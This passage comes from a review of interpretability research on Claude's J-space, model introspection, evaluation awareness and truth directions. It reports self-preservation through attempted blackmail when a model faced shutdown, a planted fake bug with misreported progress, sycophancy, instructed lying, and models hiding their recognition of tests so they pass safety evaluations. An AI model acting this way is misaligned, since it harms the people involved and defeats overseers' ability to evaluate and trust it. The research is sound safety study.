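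Swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the vector for "spider" already contains some of the vector for "8", since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth. The researchers also made vectors for the middle step without the lens and split them, as before, into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, or 6% when they held the J-space fixed.

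The same swap works across different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that the currency became the yuan. If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one swap would not change all these answers. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the intended answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap, especially numbers. Either the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors for number words are not the ones it uses.

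### What a model does without the J-space

Some tasks use information that appears in the J-space but don't depend on its being there. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read the question. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the J-space readings about equally often in all these tasks, so a word's appearance in them doesn't establish that the task depends on it.

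In another case, the information enters the J-space only when a question requires it. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to track how many characters it has used. During this task the lens showed no numbers, and a swap that would turn any count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the count appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

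The researchers also suppressed the J-space more generally, removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position over a band of layers. They spared vectors for words that the model was already likely to output next, to avoid simply blocking its answers. Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and extracted answers from passages about as well as before. With the widest band, performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because written steps replace intermediate results that it would otherwise have to hold internally.

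Suppressing the J-space also made three Claude models write in a flatter, more mechanical style when asked to narrate their stream of consciousness. The same happened when they described someone waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore supports descriptions of experience whoever they are about, so the result is poor evidence that the models were reporting an experience of their own.

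These findings suggest why a model might give the right sum but describe the wrong method. When Opus 4.5 is given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its top J-lens readings are 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. The lens shows these values but not the operations that produce them. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team, distinguishes finding the variables in a computation from finding the algorithm, and says the J-lens does the first. His comments appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited and published. A model could therefore have 21 available to report, but not how it added 4 and 17. In the same collection, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the mismatch between a model's arithmetic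 and its stated method to the explanations people invent for their own choices, but say the evidence for such a split in the J-space is still insufficient.

### Is the J-space a workspace?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processors working unconsciously in parallel, and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace broadcasts it to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space does a similar job, from a little over a third of the way through the network until shortly before the output. In those layers, MLPs amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and about 1% of attention heads are especially good at copying J-space content to later positions. Disabling these heads cut the rate at which the model reported an injected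 concept from 54% to 9%, whereas disabling random heads in the same layers did not lower it.

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark. In an early draft, they found no evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace that they observe in brains. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names. Early layers represented the two countries in proportion to the blend, but from about the depth where the J-space becomes active, the activation settled near one country or the other. The capacity was also smaller than it first appeared. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, but when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at any point, which is closer to the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. Dehaene and Naccache still see large differences from humans,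 since a transformer has no recurrent loops within a single pass, no body, and no lasting memory of past conversations.

A more basic doubt is whether the J-space is a single thing. In the same commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that some representations are available for report and reasoning, but want more evidence that these rely on shared machinery. The J-lens might simply select for representations with broad influence on the network. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) give this suspicion some mathematical support in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They derive that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow strongly and consistently as they pass through the layers. They say this explains earlier empirical results, and take no position on whether there is a workspace. Strong amplification by MLPs is therefore weaker evidence for a workspace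 than the experiments with swaps and disabled attention heads, which test what happens when the content changes or fails to spread.

Nanda and two collaborators partly replicated the results on another model, the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B, using a J-lens built from 25 prompts. They reproduced the effect on verbal report weakly and the effect of instructions moderately well, and could read and change intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts. In two-step factual questions, they found no clear evidence of separate steps, because swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of mistakes or because Qwen is weaker than Claude. Nanda is still convinced that models store intermediate variables in a space like this one, but is less sure about its detailed structure.

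These findings do not settle whether models have experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the question. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* criticizes the J-space as an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. That objection is about consciousness, and the validity of the swap experiments does not depend on it.

### What post-training adds

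A base model already has a J-space, but post-training changes whose reactions appear in it. Gurnee and colleagues gave a base model and its post-trained version a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for pain. When the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the post-trained model's J-space readings included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" while it was still processing the message. The base model's readings at the same point were words such as "pain" and "now", whatever the dose. In similar tests, the two models wrote similar replies, but the base model tended not to represent the assistant's reaction until the reply began.

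Other readings look like self-monitoring. When the post-trained model was playing a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high at the start of its turn. In another test, the researchers started the model's reply with a choice it had previously rejected. "BUT" then appeared strongly, much more so than in the base model, yet the model went on to argue for the choice in 88% of cases. Evidently, a model can represent an objection in a form it could put into words, yet leave it out of what it writes.

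When the base and post-trained models were told not to think about something while copying a sentence, the forbidden concept appeared in their J-space in nearly every trial. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" also appeared there in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, but they haven't shown that the words are a response to the failure rather than to the instruction. It would be hard to tell with so few successful trials for comparison.

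If models reason silently using things they could say, then training them to say something different when interrupted should also change how they behave when uninterrupted. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They cut off 10,000 of Haiku 4.5's task transcripts partway through and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The same model wrote the answers, with its prompts including twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, which states the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The researchers then deleted the principles from the prompts and trained the model on the answers alone.

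Neither test included a prompt to reflect. In the first, an agent had failed to find a software bug, planted a fake one, and then had to summarise its progress. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the fake bug as real. In the second, the system prompt gave the model a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, and training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were more common in the J-space before the model replied. Removing the vectors for 176 such words raised the trained model's score on the first test to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25, which suggests that these representations produced most of the improvement. On the second test, removing the vectors for 63 words raised the trained model's score to 0.23 but also raised the original model's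 to 0.48, so the effect is less specific to training. Nanda points out that other theories could have motivated the same training method, and considers its success little evidence for the J-space in particular.

### Can models describe what training has taught them?

The J-space experiments concern what is active while a model processes a text, but models can also sometimes describe their dispositions. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices without describing the choices as risky, and the models then called themselves risk-seeking (recounted in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*). Similarly, a model trained on insecure code can say that it writes insecure code. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report such behaviours, calls the ability unreliable in models without this training.

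Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using weights, such as how much price should count relative to noise, that were randomly generated so the models couldn't guess them from common sense. The models never saw the weights, and reported them in a separate conversation where they couldn't see their earlier choices. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, the reports correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 before training. These results don't establish whether the models monitor their decisions or retrieve a fact about themselves that training also stored.

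Another test of self-knowledge is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same record of that behaviour. If so, it has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Binder and colleagues found such an advantage in 2024, but later results are mostly discouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on how each responds to altered prompts, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions with their behaviour in nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving in to pushback or lying under pressure. The correlation was 0.04, or 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched the models' behaviour just as well, with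 a correlation of 0.28. The only reliable effect of asking about the model itself was a lower predicted rate of harmful behaviour. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks, but neither universal nor reliable.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, have gone furthest in looking for a mechanism. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with random weights on five attributes. Gregor Samsa, for instance, chooses between washing machines. They trained only adapters, small sets of extra weights added to each layer. Good choices came well before good reports:

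| Training step | Match between choices and the trained weights | Match between choices and self-report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Both columns give correlations. When the researchers removed adapter layers one after another, the later version responded to removals five or six layers earlier in the network, which suggests that the preferences had moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the model already has machinery for putting information into words, and that preferences stored too late in the network cannot reach it. In a further experiment that supports this, Qwen3-14B never learned to report its preferences accurately when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

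The study also estimated how much each adapter component mattered for making choices and for reporting the preferences behind them, in 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. The similarity between the two patterns of importance averaged 0.34 in accurate models and 0.08 in inaccurate ones. Comparing these patterns can help identify models that report accurately without anyone checking what the reports say. The comparison locates a difference between accurate and inaccurate models, but does not explain how a stored preference becomes a stated number. The preferences also belonged to invented characters, so the result may not apply to a model's own aims.

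The role of middle layers fits the J-space account, in which content has to reach the right layers before a model can report it. Comparing J-lens readings of the accurate and inaccurate models would test the connection. Wang and colleagues found that models can sometimes describe a learned disposition even when training adds only a constant vector. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the mechanism resembles the one that detects injected vectors in concept injection, as do Macar and colleagues. A simpler possibility is that a vector that makes risky choices more likely also makes the word "risk-seeking" more likely, so the model could describe itself correctly without representing anything about itself.

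### What decides which contents enter the J-space?

Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism. They know that the task matters, since a character count enters the J-space when someone asks for it and stays out when the model only has to break a line. But they can't say which components detect the need for the count and bring it in, or predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. Their rule of thumb is that flexible reasoning depends on it and automatic processing does not, but they also suggest that independence from the J-space could define automatic processing, which would make the rule true by definition. The rule also gives little guidance in practice. For example, suppressing the J-space badly damaged answers to trivia questions, but not to multiple-choice questions that also test knowledge.

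Less is known about processing outside the J-space. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in a model's activations, and most sparse autoencoder features lie outside it. Those features mainly concern syntax and bookkeeping, but not all processing outside the J-space is low-level. Such processing was enough to keep a passage in Spanish and to notice a sentence in the wrong language.

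Some of what appears to lie outside the J-space may be inside it but undetectable with the lens. The lens can identify a concept only if a single token names it, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate. Researchers can't make sense of some readings, and the lens shows almost nothing readable in the first third of the network. That could be because of how the model works or because the method fails there. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, can express more, but their descriptions may include made-up content.

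Anthropic already uses the J-lens to look for unstated reasoning in safety tests, including one that tempts a model to blackmail someone. But Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that every sophisticated plan must pass through the J-space. Misaligned behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might run outside the J-space, as line-breaking does.

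## How does a model recognise that it is being tested?

Situational awareness includes at least three kinds of knowledge: that the model is an AI, how developers trained it, and whether its current conversation is a test or ordinary use. A model may have some of these without the others. For example, it could describe its training accurately and still mistake a staged conversation for a real one.

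There is little evidence from model internals about how models represent being an AI. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, at the start of a specially trained model's replies. "Ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot" ranked high even when the user had only asked for a recipe or a multiplication, so information about being an AI can at least be decoded at that point.

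Evidence about models' knowledge of their own training comes mostly from their behaviour. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional company's X100 models. The documents said that these models put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Qwen then began to do the same. It had learned a rule about a kind of model and applied it to itself, but the study did not trace how.

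Most internal research concerns evaluation awareness, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass safety tests and still be unsafe in use.

### What testers can see from outside

Developers publish a system card with each major model, reporting its test results. By late 2025, system cards had to account for models that noticed they were being tested. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told testers it suspected a test, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research could not rule out that this partly explained the model's low rates of deception. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a later case from an Anthropic system card, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

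The usual measure is spoken awareness, the share of replies in which a second model finds an explicit statement that this is a test. It can fall while recognition rises. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, which the UK AI Security Institute had compared with Opus 4.5:

| Model | Identifies an evaluation when asked afterwards | Mentions being evaluated unprompted |
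| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

Someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that the newer model was less aware. Asking the model afterwards can also mislead, because the question may prompt a judgement that the model had not made during the task.

More recent system cards treat evaluation awareness as an ongoing limit on how their results can be interpreted. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections on measuring unspoken evaluation awareness and on inhibiting the internal representations of that awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports "significant" rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded. In September, six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning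 that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

### Reading recognition from activations

Activations might reveal recognition that a model does not mention. Heidari and colleagues looked for it in six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights, using 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair the task is the same, but one version has a framing such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The average difference between the two gives a direction at each layer:

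v = average of [ h(real user) − h(AI evaluator) ]

The probe scores a new prompt as more test-like the further its activation lies towards the evaluator end of v. The researchers then tried the probe on real user requests and on questions from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. It separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in every model, but it did worse than chance at some other layers.

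The same models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge model scored their replies to 1,000 MASK prompts from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation), and at least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the judge's stayed below 0.19 at every layer. Because so many scores are zero, this low correlation is not clear evidence that representing a test is separate from mentioning it. If 5% of replies mention a test, even a probe that ranked all of those above all the others would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.38. Random directions are a fairer comparison, and in four of the six models the probe's peak correlation was no higher than theirs. So the direction can separate benchmark questions from user requests without predicting which benchmark questions the model will remark on.

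Heidari and colleagues steered four of the six models along the direction and found that it affected what they said. Pushing towards the evaluator end raised the average judge score by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and many settings produced empty replies. Pushing the other way could not lower the scores much, since they were already close to zero.

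The signal was also present before assistant training, since both Olmo3 base models already separated the two kinds of prompt, though less well. Supervised fine-tuning changed the direction (its cosine similarity to the base model's was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger), and later training barely changed it further. But in the larger model, the share of replies with some sign of awareness kept growing, from 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning to 6.1% in the final reasoning model, so a new direction of this kind does not explain the increase.

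### Is it the purpose of the prompt or its format?

A benchmark question usually looks like an exam, and a request from a user usually doesn't. Suppose a dataset contains these two prompts:

- Test: "Which of these is a sign of dehydration? (A) Dark urine (B) Rash (C) Earache"
- Real use: "my son's been sick all night, how do i tell if he's dehydrated?"

A model could correctly distinguish a tester's multiple-choice question from a parent's worried message by looking for lettered options, without recognising why either was written. To find out whether it does this, researchers also need multiple-choice questions from real users, such as a student asking for help with a worksheet, and worried messages written by testers to see how the model treats parents.

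Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They first asked 37 models to classify ordinary transcripts as evaluation or deployment, and 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans in an earlier study. Instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

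A follow-up test used a dataset by Devbunova that contains exam-style and casual prompts from both evaluations and real use. The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.644 to 0.491, both close to guessing. These two models were right about more than 90% of the exam-style prompts from evaluations but almost none of those from real use, so much of the apparent ability to recognise a test was recognition of the exam format.

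The models' stated reasons support the same conclusion, at least for small models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion weights, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details such as invented websites. Near 12 billion weights, this fell to about 60%, and about 35% concerned a remembered benchmark or an inference about the prompt's purpose. Stated reasons can be wrong, as they were when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it did addition, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each word of a prompt contributed to the classification. In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens supplied about 70% of the signal, compared with about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. This supports the idea that larger models use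 more of the context, although they could still be responding to style, which can be spread over many words.

When Nayan and colleagues reworded test prompts, Gemma2-9B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 0.575 to 0.338, but a probe trained on the original wording still scored at least 0.98. They conclude that the rewording disrupts the model's answer but leaves its representation intact. But the prompts come from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a standard benchmark, and *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports that a classifier that only counts words separates the dataset's test and deployment items with an AUROC of 0.993. The reworded prompts may keep enough of the original vocabulary and subject matter for a probe to separate them in the same way.

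Noël's main experiment varied the framing sentences that researchers use to build their probes, combining six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of suggesting ordinary use to make 36 versions of the same probe. On four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores. Two directions built from different wordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, whereas two built from the same wording and different tasks were almost identical. A score from one pair of framings therefore can't show that one model is more aware than another, though Noël says the results don't mean that models fail to represent tests.

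### Does the signal move as models grow?

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) looked for the layer where such a probe works best. Depth here runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

| Family | Smaller models | Larger models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.96 (1.5B), 0.97 (3B) | 0.02 (14B), 0.03 (32B) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.89 (2B), 0.98 (9B) | 0.30 (27B) |
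| Llama 3.2 | 0.38 (1B) | 0.43 (3B) |

In Qwen and Gemma, the best layer moves from the end of the network towards the beginning as models get larger, though the smallest Qwen model, whose best layer is at a relative depth of 0.33, does not fit the trend. The two Llama models are too close in size to provide much evidence. Manek tentatively suggests that small models piece the distinction together from surface cues late in processing, while large ones represent it more abstractly and earlier.

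The early peaks in the large Qwen models may reflect vocabulary rather than an abstract judgement. Manek recorded activations at the input to each layer, and in a model with 48 layers, a depth of 0.02 is the input to the first one. No attention head has combined information from different tokens at that point, so Manek's average over each prompt records little more than which words the prompt contains. That could be enough to produce an early peak, because word counts alone can almost perfectly separate this benchmark's two classes.

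The location of the peak is also unstable. Noël found that resampling the test items typically moved it across 26% of the network, and in one case 83%, because several layers score about equally well. Noël also scrambled the labels used to build Manek's probes for four Qwen models. The resulting directions carried no information about evaluation, yet their scores were still 70% to 116% as far from chance as the published ones. The peak's depth may shift with model size, but this measurement is too imprecise to establish that.

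### The blackmail scenario

Probes trained on exam questions reveal little about how a model reacts to a staged crisis. Gurnee and colleagues studied such a crisis with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model is an assistant with access to email. It reads that an executive is having an affair, then that the same executive intends to shut it down that day. The model therefore has a possible motive for blackmail and the material to carry it out.

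The researchers applied the J-lens while the model was reading the prompt, before it had written anything. The readings included "leverage", "scandal" and the first part of "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "preservation" at the announcement of the shutdown. "Leverage" reappeared just before the model's turn, alongside "threatening" and "solution". But "fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt, which suggested that the model had recognised the situation as staged.

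To test whether this recognition affected the model's decision, Gurnee and colleagues collected 28 words and word fragments clearly related to artificiality, such as "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing". Each had been among the top 20 readings somewhere in six versions of the scenario. They removed the matching J-lens directions from the residual stream at every token position, in the layers where the J-space is active, and ran each version 30 times with and without the removal.

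| | Normal model | Test-related directions removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

Normally, the model tended to begin its reasoning by calling the situation a test of its ethics, and then declined to act. With the directions removed, it treated the shutdown as real, and in a minority of runs it concluded that blackmail was its only option.

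These representations therefore affect the model's behaviour, which a probe reading alone could not show. A tester who saw no blackmail in 180 runs would have had no sign that the model could attempt it in this scenario. But recognising the test is clearly not the only thing that keeps the model from blackmail, because it still declined in the large majority of altered runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation.

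The 7% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail someone in ordinary use, where nobody removes these directions and few situations are so neatly arranged. The comparison also leaves some doubt about why behaviour changed. Removing 28 directions at every position may disrupt more than the recognition of a test, and removing directions for a similar set of unrelated words would help rule this out. The original directions might also encourage caution whether or not the model takes the scenario to be a test.

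### Neurons that carry both recognition and refusal

An overlap of this sort exists in at least one model. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) examined reasoning in which QwQ-32B had said it was being tested. It compared each neuron's activity in the sentences that said so with its activity in the rest of the same text. A neuron here is one number inside an MLP, which the MLP multiplies by a fixed vector and adds to the residual stream. The study then held the 5,000 neurons with the largest differences at their average values for the other sentences.

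In QwQ-32B and three training stages of OLMo 3, verbalised awareness of being tested ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, depending on the benchmark. Fixing the activations of a set of neurons identified separately for each model reduced it to at most 1.4%, while fixing random neurons in the same layers had little effect. Fixing the identified neurons also reduced verbalised awareness on benchmarks that had not been used to find them, and it did not lower accuracy on tests of general ability.

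These neurons may have more to do with writing about tests than with recognising them, because of how Feng and colleagues selected the neurons. One neuron directly promotes the words "test", "testing" and "tests". Feng and colleagues tried to separate the two roles by measuring a probe's score for evaluation awareness before the model began responding to a prompt. Fixing 30,000 of the selected neurons lowered the score by 1.98, while fixing as many random ones lowered it by 1.07. This is some evidence that the selected neurons also affect recognition, but the drop from fixing random neurons was over half as large, and the probe has the weaknesses described above.

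Fixing the neurons also made QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests. The obvious explanation is that a model that no longer thinks it is being tested relaxes. But refusals fell even on questions where the model had not mentioned a test in either condition, from 56.5% to 46.4% with 30,000 neurons fixed, compared with 54.5% for random neurons. Feng and colleagues therefore tried a second version of the intervention. They left each MLP's output along the model's refusal direction as it was and changed the rest:

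new output = original output + (change from fixing the neurons, minus its refusal component)

This intervention suppressed talk of tests about as well but restored roughly half of the lost refusals. An estimated 48% to 57% of the drop in refusals came from the neurons' own contribution to the refusal direction, and at most 4% to 10% came from the missing text about tests. The remaining 39% to 47% is an upper limit for the effect of weaker unspoken recognition of tests, since it includes any other internal changes.

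When suppressing a model's representation of "this is a test" leads to worse behaviour, the cause may therefore be partly that the suppression directly reduces refusal. That could apply to the blackmail result, although declining to blackmail someone differs from refusing a harmful request, and Sonnet 4.5 may be organised differently from QwQ-32B.

Recognising a test does not always make a model safer. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers together, after finding that steering other models at a single layer had little effect. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the model's compliance with harmful requests by up to 7.5 percentage points, while steering towards "deployment" lowered it. Random vectors of matching size had no such effect. They also tested changes to the prompt, instead of steering, across 35 models. Telling a model that a grader would assess its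 response lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average, and telling it that the situation was real lowered compliance by 5.8.

Recognising tests may not be a single ability with a single effect, because measures of it do not reliably rise and fall together from model to model. Nayan and colleagues compared six such measures, including how well models classify transcripts, how well a probe performs, and how much framing changes models' responses to harmful requests. Only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. Models that were better at classifying transcripts were less affected by how a harmful request was framed (a correlation of −0.79), and this was not simply because they were larger.

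### From cues to a judgement to a decision

By December 2026, researchers could decode the distinction between tests and ordinary use in many open models and steer it in several. In QwQ-32B and OLMo 3, they had narrowed talk of tests down to a few thousand neurons. But no published circuit explained how a model gets from cues to a judgement about whether it is being tested, or from that judgement to a decision such as whether to refuse. A circuit for the first step would have to show which components detect different kinds of evidence, such as a suspiciously convenient email or a lettered list of options, and what happens when a prompt looks staged but the system prompt describes it as real. Singh and Chaudhary wrote in September 2026 that the mechanisms of detection "remain unknown". Two months later, Feng and colleagues had found part of a link between the neurons and refusal, but had not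 traced how prompts activate those neurons.

Without such an account, it is hard to tell whether a model has recognised a particular test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues built their § model to measure this difficulty. They taught it to put the sign in its answer when it recognises a test, then trained it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. The sign responds to more than the format of a question. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers by default, in 94.3% when the model was told in the system prompt that this was an evaluation, and in none when it was told the opposite.

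They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, using methods built on the original model. Across four datasets, the median AUROC was 0.66 for the best linear probe and 0.72 for the best J-lens reading. An activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation, reached 0.63. Results varied widely by dataset. The J-lens reading scored 0.82 on ordinary user conversations but 0.52, about chance, on a set of prompts written to contain cues of a test.

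A model that labels its own recognition of tests would be a good place to look for the missing circuit, since researchers could check each step against the label. But the findings might not extend to the cases that matter most for safety. The § model relies mainly on signs of an exam question. It marked 99.7% of its answers to the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, but only 0.2% of its answers to the collection of staged office crises that includes the blackmail scenario, and 0.4% when told outright that it was being evaluated. The original model, which was not trained to hide its suspicions, remarked on the tester's intentions in 13.5% of its answers to the same crises.

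## What happens inside a model when it says something it represents as false?

A model that recognises a test could use this to mislead its testers, and misleading people often involves saying something false while representing it as false. Most research on this uses simpler cases than strategic deception, which serves a goal. Three different processes can end in the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney":

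- Error: a user asks for the capital, and the model never reliably learned it.
- Agreement with a user's mistake, or sycophancy: the model answers "Canberra" to a plain question, but agrees with a user who says it is Sydney.
- Instructed lying: the prompt tells the model to give a false answer, and it does.

Researchers separate sycophancy from error by checking what the model says without pressure. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), for example, counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly. When a model is instructed to lie, its written reasoning sometimes shows that the truth was available. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026), a Gemma model playing a liar settled on option (D), wrote "Is (D) false? Yes" and then answered (D). A model can also lie without writing such a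 check, so researchers look for one in its activations.

### Finding a direction for truth

Researchers usually find a truth direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements, such as "Paris is in Japan", from the average for true ones, such as "Paris is in France". They find a direction for evaluation awareness in the same way, using different averages. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth directions transfer between datasets. According to *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), they also showed that intervening along the direction has causal effects. Researchers can therefore both decode and steer a model's representation of truth, at least for simple statements.

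A probe based on such a direction might detect wording instead of truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this by comparing Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier that uses only the words. After training on comparisons of numbers, the word classifier scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish translations, close to guessing. With the same training, the probes scored 0.97 in models with 13 and 70 billion weights, which wording can't explain. But when the training statements all said that one number was larger than another and the test statements said "smaller", the 13-billion-weight model's probe scored 0.07. It was wrong almost every time, as one would expect if it had learned whether the first number was bigger.

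*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recounts a similar problem with negation, found by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler. They found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and that truth needs a two-dimensional space, with one direction for whether the statement is negated.

How far a truth direction generalises also depends on the kind of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested Llama-3.3-70B on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked on the others, but probes for factual truth did little better than chance on sycophantic answers (AUROC about 0.55). A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a general direction exists. However, steering along it slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along directions specific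 to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers. The model may therefore not use the most general truth direction, even though researchers can read it. In November 2026, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* still described whether correctness lies along a single direction as under active study.

### The heads that sycophancy and lying share

A model that agrees that Sydney is Australia's capital may have failed to detect the error, or detected it and agreed anyway. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues for the second explanation, using evidence from twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

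The study builds on earlier work that localised instructed lying to a few heads. *Interpretability of LLM Deception*, from 2024, induced 20 models to lie knowingly and found that a sparse set of layers and attention heads caused the lying. Pandey also cites a 2023 study by Campbell, Ren and Guo, which found 46 such heads in Llama-2-70B, and a 2025 study by Huan and colleagues, in which intervening on 12 of 1,024 heads reduced lying to the rate of ordinary hallucination.

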